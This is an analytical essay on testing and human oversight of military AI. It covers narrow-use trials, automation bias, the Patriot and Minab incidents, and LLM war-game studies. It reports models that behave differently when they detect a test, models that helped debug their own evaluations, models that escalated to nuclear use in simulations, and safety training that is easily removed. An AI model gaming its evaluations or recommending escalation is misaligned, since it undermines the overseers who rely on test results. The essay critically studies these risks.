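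They object to AI developers setting their own risk thresholds, and so criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set the target itself. The Safety Integrity Levels, an engineering scale they cite, illustrate the precision they have in mind. A safety function at the lowest level may fail on 1 to 10 per cent of the occasions when it is needed, and one at the highest level on at most 0.01 per cent. A promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" specifies no such failure rate.

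Another weakness is a lack of independence. The British directive on dependable AI requires a separate team to hold the data for the final check, but IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used for their own evaluations.

AI companies do not present their tests as complete. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. Supporters of wider military use can also reply that the alternative to a model is a tired analyst who makes mistakes too. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A shared model, like a fleet of identical drones, can also fail everywhere at once, while one analyst's mistake usually affects one report.

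Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, likewise judge that current safety methods cannot guarantee that leading models will be reliable in military use, partly because models have escalated in war games. This is a strong objection to approving a model for whatever a headquarters may ask of it, but a weaker one to approving it for a single, narrow job.

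### What a narrow job makes possible

If the army uses a model only to copy map references from field reports into a form, ordinary software can check that each reference appears, character for character, in the report it came from, and reject any that does not. The model may still invent a reference, but it will reach the form only if it happens to match one in the report.

The software cannot catch a reference that the model has left out, so testers measure omissions using reports whose contents they know. If the model misses nothing in 3,000 independent and representative reports, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. No drone range could run that many tests overnight, but a computer could. The trial would therefore fit within even the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models.

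Restricted permissions limit the harm from behaviour that the trial did not reveal. The model can read the reports but cannot edit the target list or contact other computers. Conventional software enforces those limits, even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A log records the model's version, the request, the source reports and the output, so investigators can trace a mistake. The army keeps the approved version until a new one has passed its own trial.

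This arrangement meets much of Khlaaf and Myers West's demand for evidence about a specific use, although someone still has to decide whether one missed reference in 1,000 is acceptable. It does not ensure that the reports are true, so if the enemy has planted a false location, the model will copy it. The trial also provides no evidence about which of the listed places the army should attack, but a busy officer may type that question into the same window if the software allows it.

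Narrow approvals also take a lot of work. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplied a model for ten jobs and updated it four times a year, testers would have to run 320 trials annually. A presidential memorandum signed that June called for military AI to be reliable and controllable, but it did not name an office to check this or direct any money to the work.

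## Does a human operator catch the errors that testing misses?

Armed forces often answer doubts about testing by promising that a person will check what the machine proposes. For example, an officer who asks a language model where to attack still has to approve the attack. That approval makes the attack safer only if the officer can recognise a wrong answer and is free to reject it.

### When is a person a real safeguard?

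Suppose a system recommends attacking a building that it labels as a barracks, but the building is now a clinic. To catch the mistake, the reviewing officer needs time to look at the evidence, and some of that evidence has to come from outside the system, such as a new photograph. The officer also has to understand the system's limits, such as that it displays a ten-year-old label the same way as a new one. The officer also needs the authority to refuse, even when a superior is waiting for targets.

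One missing condition can make the others useless. For example, an officer with a whole day to study a building will still approve the attack if every screen draws on the same outdated record.

The value of the check depends on two rates. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Out of N recommendations:

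wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − c)

correct targets rejected = N × (1 − e) × f

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, of which 5 per cent are wrong. The reviewers are hypothetical.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught (c) | Correct targets rejected (f) | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Rushed | 10% | 0% | 45 | 0 |
| Careful | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 |
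| Suspicious | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 |

The suspicious reviewer prevents the most wrongful attacks but also cancels 95 valid ones, which a commander may not tolerate for long. Predicting how such a team will perform requires knowing both rates, but Helmer and colleagues found that testers rarely measure either.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or only when its crew orders it to. On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot battery began tracking the second one. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is the official British account.

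The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its classification rules had to cover many such missiles from around the world, so they were very broad, and a jet descending to land fit them. On their radar screen, the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

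The missing reply seemed to confirm the computer's answer, but the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications set was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

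The crew had the authority to hold fire. The British board of inquiry judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered general threats rather than false alarms. Waiting would also have risked their lives if the jet had been a missile.

The board named eight contributory factors, including the classification rules, the rules of engagement, the training and the fault in the Tornado. The American inquiry concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The aircraft was therefore lost even though the human check worked as its designers intended.

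Two more incidents followed within eleven days. On 25 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, and on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing the pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004). Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that before the F/A-18C was shot down, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired once they were ready.

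The Defense Science Board found in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. A system that mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile would have reported about 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control. Misidentification has continued. In December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook an American fighter for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

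### Experiments on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid might not be. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those working without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

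Professional experience helps, but only partly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists alike were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent for the inexperienced radiologists and about 45 per cent for the very experienced.

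In a simulated drone mission run by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), participants saw a rapid series of pictures of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one of them as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in roughly two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. The participants were civilians and the pictures were hard to remember, so deferring to a seemingly competent partner was not foolish. But a target analyst with a few seconds and an unclear image may be in a similar position.

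In the largest study with a military theme, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, which they described as more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

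A short introductory course could therefore leave operators more trusting without teaching them when to doubt. This is a guess, because Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' existing knowledge rather than training them. Their participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake. All these experiments show that over-trust is common, but they cannot give the value of c for a particular headquarters.

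Reliable systems make checking harder, because the reviewer gets little practice at finding mistakes. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer will see an error about once every 20 working days. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to a system can also erode the skills an officer needs to assess a target independently.

### The dispute over Lavender

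Lavender is Israeli military software that, according to its critics, marked people in Gaza for attack. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew from a manual check of several hundred cases that about 10 per cent were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake.

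One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check would catch the error if Lavender had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male civilian who had a name similar to a militant's or used a militant's old telephone.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army has not published records showing how long the examinations took. Part of the disagreement is about how the rule was applied, since an army can require an independent examination but allow only 20 seconds for it.

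### Operation Epic Fury

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials say that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Kane and Chaudhry write that the campaign's pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that it reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

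Maven and Claude helped to produce roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, so this rate does not show how long an officer spent on each. But checking each target independently for one hour would have occupied 125 analysts for an eight-hour shift. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the time available for reviewing intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

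Trained reviewers are also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. His remarks appear in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

### What went wrong at Minab?

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor gave the total as 156.

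Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that the preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible and blamed a targeting mistake. Several other news organisations have confirmed American involvement through their own sources. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump has said that nobody may ever know what happened. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late November 2026.

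The broad history of the data error is also well supported. The building once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but the Iranians fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago. An official told the Associated Press that an American analyst had identified it as a school as early as 2019 (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026), but the people who prepared targets did not know. The Decoder reports that the analyst recorded the change in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that the building was an approved target and was recorded as a factory.

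According to CNN's sources, the databases also contained alerts that information on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and senior commanders bypassed the alerts to act faster. Two of these sources linked that decision directly to the attack on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If the sources are right, the commanders had reason to doubt the target and the authority to stop the attack.

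### What was AI's part in the strike?

The military is known to have used Maven in the campaign, with Claude inside it, but that does not show what the software did with this building. The wrong entry had been in the database since before Claude existed, so a team using only paper maps and that database could have made the same mistake.

A Bloomberg investigation in September 2026 made more specific claims, citing officials familiar with the unpublished inquiry. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, reports that these officials listed heavy reliance on AI, old intelligence, a wrong classification and a compressed schedule among the causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus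 believes that a person made the final decision.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), another summary of the Bloomberg report, has a headline that goes further than its evidence, but it usefully reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised.

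Other sources blame people alone. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that humans were responsible, and a Lawfare article blames Pentagon practice rather than the presence of AI. Claude's role is unknown. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part it had played, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*.

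The best-supported explanation is therefore an old human error that several human checks failed to catch. AI may have contributed by increasing the number of targets faster than the number of people able to check them. This is plausible but unproven, because the commanders might have skipped the same checks under pressure without Maven. The inquiry's records could help settle the question if they show who looked at the entry, for how long and on which screen.

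Staff cuts had also weakened the checks. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped work on updating the lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. According to Erfan, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site.

### Can better tools make people more reliable?

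People also make fatal mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. If the crew had trusted the computer more, they might not have shot the airliner down.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen them when the AI was better. An army should therefore compare the team with both the analyst alone and the software alone.

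Humans and AI can work well together when the combination is well designed, as a Swedish trial of breast screening shows. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to normal screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent only the riskiest scans to two radiologists. Screening with AI support detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for normal screening, with the same rate of false alarms and 44 per cent less reading work. The hospitals could also confirm suspected cancers with further tests, so they learned when the radiologists and the AI had been wrong.

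Armed forces often lack that feedback. Cohen reports that four months after Minab, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official replied that the separate inquiry was meant to replace that review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", no matter who made the decision.

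Evidence from earlier wars gives little reason to assume that AI will reduce harm by itself. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm. He also describes a 2019 attack in Syria, where Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed and a commander called in a strike. A survivor who lost an arm said that he and his two dead companions were farm workers going home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a person still had to establish who was in it.

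In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues (2000) taught participants specifically about automation bias. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer, but they were no better at noticing problems that it failed to report. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second signature on a target file may add little if both officers see the same screen.

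Changes to the interface can make people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several such designs on 199 people. In one, participants had to decide for themselves first, and in another they had to wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but participants liked them less. A targeting system could ask an analyst to describe a building from its newest photograph before showing the label in the database.

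Software can also search for reasons to reject a target. Some specialists told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), and Palantir has added a function that looks for inconsistencies. These checks help most when they use different data from the original recommendation. That may be hard, because the agency that supplies satellite images for rechecking old targets also uses Maven, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* points out.

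Commanders could measure whether human review catches errors. Airport security services insert artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. In an exercise, an army could hide known schools and clinics in a target list, have reviewers check the list at wartime speed, and count how many of those sites they reject.

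## Which risks arise between systems and states rather than inside one system?

An exercise with hidden schools and clinics can measure how well an army's reviewers catch errors in their own target lists, but it cannot show how the army's systems will behave when they encounter a rival's, because the rival will not make its systems available for testing. Both sides' systems may work as intended and still start a fight that neither government wanted.

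### How two sound systems can fail together

Suppose two hostile states, Blue and Red, each patrol a disputed border with an armed robot. Blue sets its robot to answer gunfire with 1.5 times as many rounds, because its officers believe a stronger reply deters further attacks. Red is more cautious and sets its robot to answer with 0.8 times as many. Each army tests its robot by firing at it from a fixed gun. Both robots return the right number of rounds and stop, so they pass.

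Suppose Red's robot fires ten warning rounds at a smuggler, and Blue's robot classifies them as an attack. Blue's robot fires 15 rounds, Red's replies with 12, Blue's with 18 and Red's with about 14. Blue's robot returns 1.5 times the fire it receives and Red's returns 0.8 times, so each pair of replies multiplies the fire by 1.2, and it grows tenfold in about 13 exchanges. If each exchange takes two seconds, this happens in 26 seconds, which may be less time than an officer needs to find out who is shooting.

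The shooting grows if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1. Red's choice of 0.8 made the product 1.2. If Red had chosen 0.6, the product would have been 0.9 and the incident would have faded. Blue's robot would have been the same in both cases, so no test of that robot alone could show whether the shooting would grow.

A joint trial would quickly reveal the problem. But Blue will not tell Red how its robot reacts to gunfire, because Red could use the information to provoke or evade it. The next software update would also make the information obsolete. Blue can simulate many possible versions of Red's robot, but it has to guess which ones are realistic. It can also lower its own multiplier. At 0.5, the shooting dies down against any Red multiplier below 2, but Blue's officers may worry that such a weak response invites attack.

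The think tank report *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) describes the same difficulty in real disputed areas, such as the India-China border. Soldiers there can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous system follows its programming even when the situation has changed and its commander would want something else. Human soldiers also start unwanted firefights, but they can stop partway through and reassess.

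### The flash crash of 2010

Trading programs reacted to one another in a similar way on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Prices were already falling that afternoon when a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The investor's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to official findings reported in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

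The heavy trading that day did not mean that there were plenty of buyers, as it normally would. High-frequency programs, which hold what they buy for only moments, began rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's term for this, a "hot potato" effect. It raised the trading volume, which made the investor's program sell faster. If trading doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 contracts a minute, the program would double its sales from 9,000 to 18,000.

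By 2.42 p.m. the Dow Jones index had lost 3.9 per cent. Schapiro (2010), then head of the stock market regulator, told the US Senate that it lost about another 5.5 per cent in the next five minutes. The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and most of the losses soon disappeared. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants disputed the official account, denying that the big sale had caused the crash.

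The analogy with war has limits. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, and after the crash the regulator, the SEC, worked with the exchanges on automatic pauses for any share whose price moves too far. No authority can stop two armies this way, so states would have to arrange their own pauses, for example through hotlines. Investigators could also collect trading records from everyone involved in the crash, but Blue and Red would each hold half the evidence and have reasons to hide it. Deaths in a border clash would also be permanent, whereas share prices can recover.

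Other differences make the military case less alarming. Robots have to move, aim and reload, which takes much longer than a trade. A clash between a few machines becomes a war only if governments send more forces, and they would usually have time to decide against it unless they had automated that decision too.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee (complexity), and one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in (tight coupling). Small failures that would be harmless separately can then combine into a disaster. Perrow warned that extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new connections.

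Scott Sagan describes a case of this kind in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a miswired alarm rang the bell that signaled pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

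Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have remarkably few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant practice, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes and the authority of even junior sailors to halt a landing. Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fitted better, although none of the near misses he described led to a nuclear explosion.

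When an army uses its own AI systems, it can copy much of what the carriers do, for example by letting any soldier switch off a patrol robot. But a carrier's crew becomes reliable by repeating the same operations thousands of times with people it knows. Blue's soldiers cannot practise with Red's robots, and if Red updates its software every three months, even what they learn from real encounters soon goes out of date.

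### Language models in war games

Governments may also react to each other on the advice of language models. If the models on both sides tend to recommend a stronger response, they could speed up a crisis even if people make every decision. Researchers have looked for this tendency by having models play national leaders.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting situations, for 150 games in all. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation later.

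Nuclear attacks were rare in most of these games. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose one in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, which once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it", chose one in about 7 per cent. It is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm.

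These rates are hard to interpret without knowing what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares the responses of 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with those of three models to the same crisis near Taiwan. The models simulated 80 games in each set-up. The game had no nuclear option. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. After a calm first move, 65 per cent of the human teams turned aggressive in the second, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models. The margins of error overlap, so this difference is only suggestive.

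A clearer difference appeared when the researchers described all the players on a team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths". The models' choices did not change significantly. A staff using these models to predict how foreign cabinets would behave would therefore have got much the same forecast for a cautious cabinet as for a reckless one.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival powers in 21 simulated nuclear crises, totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the game's random accidents twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

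No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them.

The rules of the game explain part of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model playing to win would therefore escalate, whatever advice it might give a real president. The percentages are also rough because they come from only 21 games.

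Other experiments also used GPT-5.2, and comparing its results across them shows how much depends on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in short scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate.

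| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Its nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play a whole crisis in which escalation won territory | Nuclear use in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer single questions, with "no escalation" among the options | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Touchent | Make the final move in a game where launching guaranteed victory | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs |

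The difference between the first two rows is smaller than it looks, because one gives a percentage of games and the other a percentage of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. To reach 64 per cent, it would need a chance of about 6 per cent per turn.

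Small changes also affect other models' decisions. In one version of Touchent's game, the model's side was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asks only once would not see this variation.

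Wording can restrain models as well as make them more aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used one small model to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. A short instruction to first think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated the model's nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

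There was no nuclear attack in the ten games played with careful instructions. This is good evidence that such instructions help, but not that they are enough, because the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of games with an attack is still 26 per cent. The war games show that a model's restraint in one set-up is poor evidence of its restraint in another. They don't show how often a model would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis, or whether a leader would listen.

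### Why might states cut their tests short?

A government can choose to test a system for longer, but it may fear that a rival will field one first. This fear can leave both sides worse off. Suppose, for example, that fielding a system first gains a state 3 points and loses its rival 3, while cutting tests loses a state 2 points through expected accidents. If both test fully, both score 0.

- If Red tests fully, Blue scores +1 by cutting its tests and 0 by testing fully.
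- If Red cuts its tests, Blue scores −2 by cutting too and −3 by testing fully.

Blue and Red each do better by cutting testing, whatever the other does, so both end up at −2 when both could have had 0. If accidents subtract 4 points instead of 2, full testing becomes the better choice in both cases. The pressure to cut testing therefore depends on how seriously governments take accidents, and a government may not count the harm its accidents do to other countries.

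Paul Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that a state may cut its tests of military AI because it believes that others are racing, even if they are not. Under the definition he uses, military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 per cent a year. American defence research on AI received about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget, which he considered far too little to qualify. That figure is now old, but his argument about testing does not depend on it.

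Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case shows that haste can lead a programme to skip vital tests, but it doesn't show that international competition has this effect.

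Armed forces also have strong reasons to test, since soldiers want weapons that work. CNAS expects the temptation to skimp on testing to be greatest just before and during a war, when delay may lead to deaths. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven technology to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

Competition can speed up the fighting too. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how his country should respond if its rivals let machines make faster decisions, even if they were bad ones. If the border robots exchanged fire every fifth of a second instead of every two seconds, the shooting would grow tenfold in under three seconds, too fast for any officer to intervene.

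### Nuclear warning and deterrence

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this to be a false alarm. He relied partly on knowledge about war that the satellites did not supply, namely that a real surprise attack would probably involve many more missiles. The likely cause of the alarm was sunlight reflecting off clouds.

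The base-rate problem that affects truck detectors is worse for systems that detect attacks, because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. If a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be correct. Even with a hundred times fewer false alarms, only about half will be. CNAS points out that machine learning is especially hard to apply to this task, because there may be too few examples of attacks to train it.

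AI could still help by quickly comparing satellite and radar data, which might identify a false alarm or give leaders a few more minutes to think. But as with the border robots, each side's reaction can set off the other's. If Blue reacts to an alarm by moving its nuclear missiles, Red's warning system may detect the movement and put Red's forces on alert, which would seem to confirm Blue's fears.

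According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments cover the final decision, but they do not stop a language model from writing the assessment that a president reads shortly before making it.

Deterrence can suffer even if every system works perfectly, because it depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. AI that could track mobile launchers or submarines would weaken that confidence. The RAND report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, argues that a rival's beliefs about such AI may matter as much as what the AI can do. A state that fears for its missiles might plan to launch them on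 warning of an attack, which would make false alarms more dangerous. More testing would not remove this risk, and a successful test of the tracking system could increase it.

Governments may also be tempted by automation because it could strengthen their nuclear threats. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. That reduced control would also make it harder to stop a mistaken launch.

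### What happens when tested technology spreads?

An army may spend years testing a drone whose software others can copy in minutes. The hardware is no great obstacle either, since the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack carried computers that cost a few hundred dollars. A militia that captures such a drone can use its target recognition without the training, operating limits or officer's approval that the original army required. If the army approved the drone for a road that carries only military trucks, its test results do not show how it will behave in a market town.

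The militia can also remove safeguards. It might take out a runtime monitor to save weight, or retrain a language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Rivera and colleagues warn that undoing a model's safety training appears to be easy. The difference in behavior between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base in their games suggests how much that training can matter.

Militias can already kill civilians with drones that a person steers by radio. Autonomy lets a few people launch many drones at once and makes jamming the radio link useless. It can also hide who is responsible. If a militia copies one of Blue's drones and sends it across the border into Red, Red's investigators may find Blue's software in the wreckage, and Red may retaliate against Blue for an attack it did not launch.

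## Who may accept the risk that remains?

No weapon is free of risk. Rifle bullets hit bystanders, and shells fall short. Someone has to decide whether the risk left after testing is tolerable, and test results alone cannot settle that. Suppose trials support an estimate of one wrongful attack per 1,000 flights of a drone. A government whose cities are under bombardment might reasonably accept that risk, while one that wants the drone for a minor border raid might not, given the same evidence.

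### Who signs for a dangerous weapon?

Under American rules, the higher the risk, the more senior the official who decides whether to accept it. Under *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to an official at the level of a programme executive officer, who typically oversees several programmes. A high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the service or of the whole department. For serious and high risks, a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree first. As of September 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of such rules under the department's newer name, the Department of War, showed no amendment to the instruction.

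The drone's safeguards cut the risk of attacking a civilian van from high to serious, so a programme executive officer can accept it instead of a top acquisition official. If the engineers had judged the mistake "occasional" instead of "remote", the decision would have stayed with the acquisition official. Staff on a rushed programme have a reason to prefer the more optimistic rating, and a few hundred trials may not show which rating is right.

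According to 2012 slides from an NDIA conference, a signature accepting risk applies only to a particular configuration, way of operating and environment, so an update can require a new signature.

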